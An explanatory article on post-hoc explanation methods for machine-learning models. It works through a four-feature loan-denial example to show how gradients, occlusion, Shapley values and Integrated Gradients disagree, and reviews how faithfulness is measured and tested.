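# Faithfulness, relevance and coherence of post-hoc explanations, and why explanation methods disagree

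## Post-hoc explanations and the three things asked of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure or sometimes by the model itself. Examples include a letter giving the reasons a bank's model turned down a loan, and a heat map marking the part of a scan behind a classifier's finding of cancer. Research on these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, terms that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use interchangeably in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched twelve large computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Most of those methods explain one output at a time, and the most common type of explanation is a number for each input feature.

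Users want at least three things from a post-hoc explanation. It should be true of the model (faithfulness), answer the question they have (relevance), and not contradict itself or what they already know (coherence). An explanation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Widely used methods also give different explanations of the same prediction, and can do so even when each works as intended.

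### Why an output needs explaining afterwards

People who train a model usually measure how often it is right, but a model can be right for a bad reason. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that responds to the highway in the background. Its accuracy looks fine when the test photographs resemble the training photographs, but it may drop sharply when the backgrounds change.

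*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) recounts a study in which researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients in those records so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given asthmatic patients lower priority.

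*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three reasons people affected by a decision may want an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. United States law also requires a creditor that denies credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the denial. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must be factors the creditor actually considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to a 1976 amendment of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders used scorecards and other simple formulas then, but the duty still applies to those that now use complex machine-learning models.

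A serious objection to post-hoc explanation is that people could use interpretable models instead. The researchers in the pneumonia study caught the asthma error because they had chosen a model whose separate effects a person can plot and read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known statement of this position, calls for models that are interpretable from the start, arguing that explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. Murdoch and colleagues are more accommodating of post-hoc methods, which leave the model unchanged. They argue that constraining a model so that people can read it works best when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and can reduce accuracy when it is complicated. The objection seems strong for credit scoring, which has a long history of scorecards, but it is less help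 to someone who has already had a decision from an opaque model and wants to know why.

### One applicant, one score

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Murdoch and colleagues call these prediction-level and dataset-level interpretations. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) add a "cohort" level between them for explanations of a subgroup. An adverse action notice is local because it has to account for one particular denial, regardless of how the model treats other people.

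A model small enough to work out by hand makes the differences between local methods visible. The loan model has four features, each equal to 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is absent: H for a short credit history, U for high utilisation of credit cards (most of the available credit is in use), D for a past delinquency and Q for recent inquiries by other lenders. The model score, here a denial score, is

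s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q

The effect sizes come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, which has no cut-off. Suppose the lender denies the loan whenever s is above 6. The applicant has all four problems, so her score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 and the lender denies the loan. Most methods also need a reference input to compare her with, often called the baseline. Here it is a clean record, with all four features at 0 and a score of 0.

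The formula multiplies H and U, so either one alone adds nothing and the two together add 4. Because of interactions like this, a local explanation for one person doesn't necessarily apply to another. If the applicant's card utilisation had been low, her short history would have added nothing to her score, and an explanation that attributed her score to it would have been false.

Nobody needs an explanation of the loan model, because its formula is already a complete account of it. The model is a useful example because we can check explanations against that formula. We usually have no such account of a neural network with millions of parameters.

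### How the methods work

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one prediction. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the model score rises as one feature rises from its present value while the others stay fixed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes it as a straight-line approximation to the model in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input. To apply it to the loan model, we have to let the features, which are 0 or 1 for real applicants, take values in between. The slope of s is then 4U for H and 4H for U, and both equal 4 because H and U are 1. The slope is 3 for D and 2.5 for Q, so the gradient attribution in the order H, U, D, Q is 4, 4, 3, 2.5.

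Occlusion resets one feature all the way to its reference value, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Resetting H lowers the applicant's score by 4, to 5.5, and resetting U does the same. Resetting D lowers it by 3, to 6.5, and resetting Q lowers it by 2.5, to 7. These drops match the gradient because s is linear in each feature taken singly and each reset changes the feature by exactly one unit. They would generally differ in a model that curves along individual features.

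These four numbers add up to 13.5, although the applicant's score is only 9.5 above the reference, because the joint effect of H and U is counted in full under each. Occlusion correctly measures each reset, since resetting either H or U alone would remove the whole 4. But reading the numbers as shares of the score would be misleading.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. To compute them for the loan model:

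1. Start from the reference input and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in some order.
2. Note how much the score rises at each switch, and credit that rise to the feature just switched.
3. Repeat for every possible order (24 orders for four features) and average each feature's credits.

In the order H, U, D, Q, switching H adds nothing because U is still 0. Switching U then adds 4, D adds 3 and Q adds 2.5. In any order where U comes before H, H adds the 4 instead. Each precedes the other in 12 of the 24 orders, so both average 2. D always adds 3 and Q always adds 2.5. The attributions for H, U, D and Q are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which sum to 9.5.

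Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They considered attributions that work by addition, where a starting value plus one number per feature reproduces the model's output, and proved that only one such attribution meets three conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets the conditions out:

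- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the model score for this input. Occlusion breaks this condition with its 13.5.
- Missingness: a feature whose value already equals the reference value gets 0. The gradient can break this one. For an applicant with a short history and low utilisation, the gradient still gives U a 4, although her U is the same as the reference.
- Consistency: if a feature's contribution in a changed model is at least as large as before in every combination with other features, its attribution does not fall.

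The same paper points out that the proof of uniqueness holds only after someone has decided how to score the model when some features are "absent". The calculation above replaces absent features with their values from the clean record, a version that Shanklin and colleagues call baseline Shapley. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee at first proposed using the model's expected output given the features that remain. That expectation reflects which feature values usually occur together in the data, so the result depends on the population of applicants as well as on the formula. Both versions are Shapley values and meet the three conditions.

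Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a method for neural networks and other models that have gradients. It moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, adds up each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled. For an image the reference might be an entirely black picture. In symbols, with x for the input, x′ for the reference and t running from 0 to 1, the attribution of feature i is

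(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

On the loan model, all four features rise together from 0 to 1, so at point t each of them equals t. The slope in the direction of H is 4U = 4t, and the integral of 4t from 0 to 1 is 2. U gets 2 by the same calculation. The slopes for D and Q are constant at 3 and 2.5. The attributions for H, U, D and Q are therefore again 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Their total is again 9.5 because the attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness.

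The straight line is one of many possible paths. Other paths still give the right total, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, but they may treat interchangeable features unequally. If the path raises H to 1 before changing U, H gets 0 and U gets 4.

The match between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is also particular to this formula. Replacing 4HU with 4H²U leaves the scores of all sixteen possible applicants unchanged, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so Shapley values and occlusion do not change either. But Integrated Gradients also uses values between 0 and 1, and it now gives H about 2.67 and U about 1.33, while the plain gradient gives them 8 and 4. The lender would never notice the change, because the two formulas differ only on inputs that no applicant can have.

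LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients or other access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier. It generates variants of the input, typically by switching features off at random, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. The linear model is usually sparse, so most coefficients are zero and only a short list of features remains. For photographs, the features are patches of similar pixels, since single pixels mean little to a person. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as one source of uncertainty in the result. On the loan model, the coefficients of H and U depend on how steeply the weights fall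 with distance from the original.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output, and it contains no importance numbers. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender turns down someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world", the smallest change that alters the outcome. But they add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since a person cannot change some things, and that several different counterfactuals may serve better than one. For the loan applicant, one of the possible counterfactuals is the same record with low card utilisation, for which the score would have been 5.5 and the lender would have approved the loan.

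A rationale only names a set of features as the grounds of a prediction. An adverse action notice has this form. Some methods pick a rationale directly, but it is more common to compute an attribution and keep the top-k features, those with the largest absolute values. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, have proposed writing adverse action notices this way, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related features into factors, computes baseline Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

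Here are the attributions of the loan denial side by side.

| Method | H | U | D | Q | Sum | Top-2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | H, U |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | H, U |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | D, Q |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | D, Q |

If the lender has to give two reasons, occlusion yields short history and high utilisation, while Shapley values yield delinquency and inquiries. Every number in the table is correct, but the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how much this applicant's score would change if one entry in her record were different. Shapley values divide the gap between her score and that of a clean record among the features without counting any effect twice, so a feature that shares its effect with another ranks lower.

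Shanklin and colleagues see a practical problem with the second list. Suppose the utilisation entry is a mistake in the credit file. Correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than either of the reasons in the notice, but an applicant whose notice names delinquency and inquiries has no reason to check it. They don't conclude that occlusion is the better method, because it can also miss factors that affect the score. If a lender adds a penalty when at least one of two problems is present, an applicant with both keeps the penalty when only one is removed. Occlusion therefore gives each problem 0, and the explanation omits the penalty.

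### Faithfulness, relevance and coherence

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Suppose the applicant asks which single correction would have got her the loan, and the lender tells her it was clearing the delinquency. That answer is false, because without the delinquency her score would be 6.5 and she would still be denied. It nevertheless fits her question and agrees with what most people believe about lending.

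Relevance is the degree to which an explanation answers its user's question. Suppose the same applicant instead receives the Shapley values, with an accurate note that they divide the difference between her score and that of a clean record. The explanation is true and its figures add up, but she wanted to know which single correction would be enough, and the figures don't show that. If she treats the largest value as advice, she will again try to correct the delinquency.

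An explanation is coherent if it does not contradict itself, the method's explanations of other inputs, or what the user already knows. Suppose a doctor asks why the pneumonia model rated an asthmatic patient as low-risk and learns that the asthma lowered the estimate. This explanation is true of the model and answers the doctor's question, but it contradicts what doctors know about asthma and pneumonia. That contradiction is valuable because it exposes a fault in the model. An explanation that contradicts itself, however, is also unfaithful, because two statements that exclude each other cannot both be true of one model.

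### What the established lists call them

Researchers have drawn up many lists of what a good explanation needs, and most contain these three ideas under other names. Murdoch and colleagues use "descriptive accuracy" for the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships a model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. They call an interpretation "relevant" if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genetic model. Their third requirement, predictive accuracy, concerns the model and its data, so a post-hoc method cannot affect it. They do not list coherence as a separate requirement, but the closest equivalent is their advice not to interpret any part of a model that shifts under small changes to the data or the model. *Not All Interpretation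 Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) uses their list as the lowest tier of a larger evaluation scheme. It adds that an accurate description can still be irrelevant to people who want to contest a system if it leaves out the values behind the system's design.

Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of explanations, of which six concern content, three presentation and three the user. Their Correctness is faithfulness. Relevance falls mostly under Context, which is how far the explanation fits the user's needs and expertise, and partly under Contrastivity, which covers "why not?" and "what if?" questions. They use Coherence only for agreement with prior knowledge and belief, and equate it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation seems right to people. Agreement among a method's own explanations falls under Consistency and Continuity. Separating these properties is useful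 because about a third of the papers that introduced a method supported it only with anecdotal evidence, a few examples that look convincing. Such examples bear on plausibility but don't establish correctness.

Sokol and Flach wrote their list as a fact sheet for developers to fill in for each explanation method, and completed one for LIME as an example. Its five parts cover functional, operational, usability, safety and validation requirements. The list includes faithfulness under the name "soundness". Relevance falls mostly under "personalisation", which they connect with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of cooperative conversation that a speaker should say only what matters at that point. Under "coherence", they ask that explanations agree with the user's understanding of the subject. They note that without a model of what the user believes, an explanation system has nothing to be coherent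 with.

These lists use the same words for different properties. For Nauta and colleagues, "consistency" means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and "continuity" means that similar inputs get similar ones. Sokol and Flach call an explanation method "consistent" if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, and "stable" if it gives the same explanation on every run. In SHAP, consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, the feature's attribution does not fall. The meanings of "completeness" differ even more. For Nauta and colleagues it is how fully an explanation describes the model, and for Sokol and Flach it is how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. For Integrated Gradients it means only that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

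## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then use it to explain each of the model's outputs. Its explanations will sound right because it was trained to imitate human ones, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model computes.

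A convincing explanation that describes the wrong mechanism may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A clumsy explanation might have made the judge suspicious. The lender's false statement that clearing the delinquency would have secured the loan is a smaller example of the same problem.

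An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, such as the explanation that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) suggest that a model with such explanations may have picked up noise in its training data. Anyone who filtered out implausible explanations would miss these faults.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy about the world. In *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe a dataset whose correct labels depend only on features A and B, while C is correlated with A and D with B. A model trained on this data may use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D is then faithful to the model, but someone who grades it against the true causes in the data will mark it wrong.

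### Why people make poor judges of faithfulness

Surveys were separating these properties by 2019. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) lists fidelity to the system separately from "persuasibility", the usefulness of an explanation to its users. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that a faithfulness test should involve no human judgement of explanation quality, because people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-provided correct answers, because those reflect what the model ought to do and we need explanations of its wrong predictions too.

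Checking whether users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would look odd and make them doubt the wrong outputs, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked.

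This objection only partly applies to forward simulation, a test in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Pinto and Paquette consider this a very direct measurement of faithfulness, because a false explanation would lead participants to wrong predictions. They designed such a questionnaire for a neural network that detects students gaming a piece of learning software. But participants must also understand the explanation to predict correctly, so a low score could mean that the explanation was false or just hard to follow.

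Jacovi and Goldberg also object to calling a method unfaithful because of a counterexample. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and anyone who searches hard enough will find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. The measures below partly answer this, since they give a number for one explanation of one prediction.

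These measures all perturb the input, run the model again, and compare how the model's score changes with the explanation. They therefore test the model's behaviour, which is narrower than its "reasoning process". If the lender replaced the loan formula with a lookup table of sixteen scores, every measure that only resets features to 0 would return the same value as before.

Shanklin and colleagues sort the measures by the claim they test, which may be that an explanation's attributions predict score changes, that the score depends on the features the explanation names, or that those features are enough to support the score. We can try the measures on the loan applicant's attributions. In the order H, U, D, Q, the gradient and occlusion both give (4, 4, 3, 2.5), while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (2, 2, 3, 2.5). Removing a feature means resetting it to 0.

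### Attributions as predictions of score changes

If an attribution gives H a 4, a reader might expect the score to fall by 4 when H goes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this expectation into a measure. Write φ for the vector of attributions, x for the input and I for the amount by which a perturbation lowers each feature, so that x − I is the perturbed input. Then

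infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Infidelity is the squared difference between the predicted and actual fall in the score, averaged over the perturbations the evaluator chooses, and lower values are better. The predicted fall is φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature, and the actual fall is s(x) − s(x − I).

The first case resets one feature at a time, with each of the four features equally likely. The gradient vector predicts falls of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which are all correct, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley vector predicts a fall of 2 for H and for U, but the score falls by 4 in each case. Its squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average to an infidelity of 2.

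Resetting all four features together lowers the score by 9.5. The gradient vector predicts a fall of 13.5, so its squared error is 16. The Shapley vector predicts a fall of 9.5, so its error is zero.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. They fix a number n, consider groups S of n features, and compute

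faithfulness correlation = corr over S of (Σ φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x∖S))

where x∖S is the input with the features in S reset to the reference. A value near 1 means that groups with larger total attributions also produce larger falls in the score. The size of the numbers doesn't matter: multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, while it would ruin the infidelity. With many features there are too many groups to try, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample, and they warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate. The loan model is small enough to try every group.

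| Features reset together | Infidelity, gradient | Infidelity, Shapley | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The two vectors tie on infidelity for pairs, but their errors are on different pairs. The gradient vector is wrong only for H and U, where it predicts a fall of 8 and the real fall is 4. The Shapley vector is exact for that pair but off by 2 on each of the four pairs that contain just one of H and U. The correlation distinguishes the vectors at this size because the gradient vector predicts the largest fall for H and U, whose removal actually causes the smallest. When all four features are removed, there is only one group, so the correlation is undefined.

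Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence on the perturbation is general. If the evaluator resets single features, occlusion achieves the lowest possible infidelity. For very small changes to single features, the best attribution approaches the gradient. If the perturbation resets the whole input to the reference, the best attributions are those that satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients. For random groups of features with a particular weighting, the best attributions are the Shapley values. These results show that infidelity unifies the methods, as Yeh and colleagues claim, and also that a good infidelity value means little to a reader who doesn't know which perturbation produced it.

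The gradient is a rate per unit of change, whereas Shapley values and Integrated Gradients already include the distance that each feature moved. The numbers are comparable here because every loan feature moves by exactly 1, but they would not be if income were measured in pounds. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

### Features the score depends on

A rationale has no numbers to check against score changes, but we can remove the features it names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define

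comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

where R is the rationale and s is the probability of the class that the model predicted. A high value means that the model relied on the named words. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them, which would be strange if they were the grounds of its prediction.

When the denial score is used in place of a probability, removing H and U, the top two features of the gradient vector, lowers the applicant's score by 4. Removing D and Q, the top two of the Shapley vector, lowers it by 5.5. Removing H and D lowers it by 7, but that pair is not the top two in either vector. Removing either H or U eliminates their whole joint effect, so a list gains nothing by naming both. Both attributions also treat H and U alike, so they give no reason to name one and leave out the other.

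An evaluator applying the measure to attributions has to decide how many features count as named. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the rationales that people marked in each dataset. They also average the measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, with a random ranking for comparison.

ERASER also allows a direct comparison of plausibility and faithfulness, because people had marked the supporting passages in these datasets. On movie reviews, attention, the weights that many language networks compute for the words they process, matched the human marks best. It scored 0.417 on a scale that ends at 1, ahead of gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. The order was reversed for comprehensiveness, with LIME at 0.187, gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129. Attention was the least comprehensive of the three on all seven datasets, but matched the human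 marks best on five of them. On the other two, LIME scored highest on both measures, so the most plausible method is sometimes also the most faithful, at least as measured by comprehensiveness.

With a deletion curve, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single number of features to remove. The evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and tracks the score. A small area under the curve is good because it means that the early removals caused most of the drop in score. For the gradient order H, U, D, Q, the applicant's score goes 9.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0. For the Shapley order D, Q, H, U, it goes 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0. The averages of these points are 4.6 and 4.0, so the Shapley order does better overall, although it is behind after one removal. The best possible order is H, D, Q, U, with an average of 3.5, even though it ranks H first and U last and the two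 play identical roles in the formula.

Image researchers have to decide what to replace a removed pixel with. Shanklin and colleagues describe one deletion procedure that sets pixels to zero and another that overwrites 9-by-9-pixel regions with random values.

OpenXAI's measure of dependence is PGI, the prediction gap on important features. It perturbs the k highest-ranked features by adding random noise where they are continuous:

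PGI = E|s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise on the top-k features

Higher values are better, and the toolkit reports the area under the curve of this quantity as k varies. The absolute value bars make every change positive, so a feature whose perturbation raises the score counts as much as one whose perturbation lowers it by the same amount. That would be awkward for a denial notice, which should name factors that count against the applicant.

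*In-Context Explainers* (2023) adapts PGI to text by removing words, which is close to resetting features in the loan model. With resets and k = 2, PGI equals comprehensiveness here, 4 for the gradient vector and 5.5 for the Shapley vector. The order reverses if we let the features take intermediate values and add a little independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Perturbing H and U, the gradient vector's top two features, then moves the score by about 4.5σ on average, while perturbing D and Q, the Shapley vector's top two, moves it by about 3.1σ. The score has a slope of 4 in both H and U, so a small change to either has a large effect, but resetting both lowers the score by only 4 in total.

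### Features that suffice

Instead of removing the named features, an evaluator can keep them and remove everything else. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R)

where s(R) is the score when only the rationale is left. Despite the name, lower is better, because a small loss means that the rationale supports the prediction nearly as well as the whole input.

| Pair named | Methods that pick it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
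|---|---|---|---|
| H, U | gradient, occlusion | 4 | 5.5 |
| D, Q | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | 5.5 | 4 |
| H, D | none of the four | 7 | 6.5 |

Keeping only D and Q retains 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair. H and D are the best pair to remove but among the worst to keep, because H adds nothing without U, which leaves only the 3 points for delinquency. The first two rows mirror each other because keeping one pair is the same operation as removing the other. A good sufficiency value for a rationale is therefore also evidence that removing all the features outside it together has little effect.

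The insertion curve is the counterpart of the deletion curve. It starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred copy of an image, and restores features in order of their attributions, so a large area under the curve is good. Starting from a clean record, the scores are 0, 0, 4, 7, 9.5 in the gradient order (average 4.1) and 0, 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 in the Shapley order (average 4.7). The gradient order restores H first, which leaves the score at 0 because H has no effect without U.

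PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, uses the same formula as PGI but perturbs the features outside the top k, and lower is better. It differs slightly from sufficiency because it tests whether the prediction holds steady when the supposedly unimportant features vary, not only when they are removed. With resets and k = 2, PGU on the loan model is 5.5 for the gradient vector and 4 for the Shapley vector, the same as sufficiency. With small noise it is about 3.1σ and 4.5σ, so the gradient vector does better again. Results from neural networks and other real models are less clear-cut. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that PGU failed to distinguish genuine explanations from spurious ones in 7 of 10 cases, and PGI in 3 of 10.

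These numbers all concern the score, but the applicant presumably cares about the decision. Keeping only D and Q preserves most of her score, but the resulting 5.5 is below the lender's cut-off of 6, so those two problems alone would not have led to a denial. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that ignore the size of score changes. Comprehensiveness records whether the prediction changes when the top k features are removed, sufficiency records whether it stays the same when only those features are kept, and both are averaged over different values of k.

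On the loan model, this change also reverses the result. The Shapley vector did better on both the deletion and insertion curves, but the gradient vector does better on both decision-based measures. Removing the top one, two or three features in the gradient order overturns the denial every time, whereas removing only D, the top feature in the Shapley order, leaves a score of 6.5 and the denial stands. Keeping only the top three features in the gradient order (H, U and D) gives a score of 7 and preserves the denial. Keeping the top three in the Shapley order (D, Q and one of the interacting pair) gives 5.5 and an approval.

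### Which claim the explanation makes

The term 4HU causes the trouble. Tests that erase parts of an input rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption but report that researchers rely on it. If the loan formula added a separate amount for each problem, the gradient and Shapley vectors would be identical, their infidelity would be 0 for every reset, and the two largest features would be the best pair both to remove and to keep.

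When features interact, each measure can rank a different explanation first. On the loan model, the gradient vector is perfect for single resets, D and Q are the most sufficient pair, and H and D are among the most comprehensive pairs. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements don't require an unusual model. They construct another four-feature model, in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and give three attributions for one of its predictions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

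In their interpretation, common forms of explanation do not specify which claim is being made. An attribution could predict the effect of changing each feature, rank the features, or select a few of them. A rationale could mean that the prediction needs the selected features, or that it needs nothing else. Whether we judge an explanation faithful therefore depends on which claim we take it to make.

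For an applicant whose notice lists two reasons, the occlusion pair is right if she wants the most effective single corrections, and the Shapley pair if she wants the largest shares of the gap. She might also take the notice to mean that she would have got the loan without these two problems, which is true of every pair because removing any two of the four brings her score below 6. She would be wrong to conclude that the two problems alone were enough to cause the rejection, whichever pair was listed, since no two of them produce a score above 5.5.

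## How far faithfulness tests can be trusted

Unlike with the loan model, nobody has a list of the features a complex model really used. A poor faithfulness score may therefore come from a bad explanation or a flawed measure, and we usually can't directly tell which.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing a feature can create an input that could never occur. Suppose a lender records how many credit cards each applicant has and what share of their credit limit is in use. If an evaluator sets the number of cards to 0 but leaves the share at 90 per cent, the record describes an applicant who could not exist. The training data contained no such records, so a change in the score may reflect how unusual the record is rather than how important the number of cards is. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. The loan model does not have this problem, because all sixteen combinations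 of its features are possible applicants, but an ordinary image network can, because a photograph with most of its pixels painted over is unlike anything in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much retraining changes the result of deleting pixels. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and it classified 76.68 per cent of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. Someone who deleted pixels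 without retraining would have attributed the whole fall to the loss of important pixels.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps without using deletion. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map. They reasoned that destroying what a network has learned should change its map. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

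Maps from the plain gradient changed in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a model. Such maps can look convincing because edges outline objects, but they don't help debug a model whose weights barely affect them.

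Integrated Gradients fell between these results. Its map still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original. When the ranking kept positive and negative values apart, its correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who looks only at which pixels are highlighted could therefore miss that the explanation no longer reflects the trained network.

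Failing these tests counts against a method, but passing them is little evidence that its explanations are faithful. A procedure that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of pixels would also pass, because its map would change whenever the weights changed.

The failures are less clear-cut than they first appeared, because they depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on constructed images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. The original result still shows that Guided Backpropagation can be insensitive to the weights, but not that it always is.

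### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues address the out-of-distribution problem by retraining after each removal. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
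4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the attributions picked out informative pixels, a new network trained without those pixels should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks for each combination.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's attributions over noisy copies of the image, did not improve on random choice either. But two variants of it, one that squares the attributions before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods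 removed more widely scattered pixels, but left the reason for future work.

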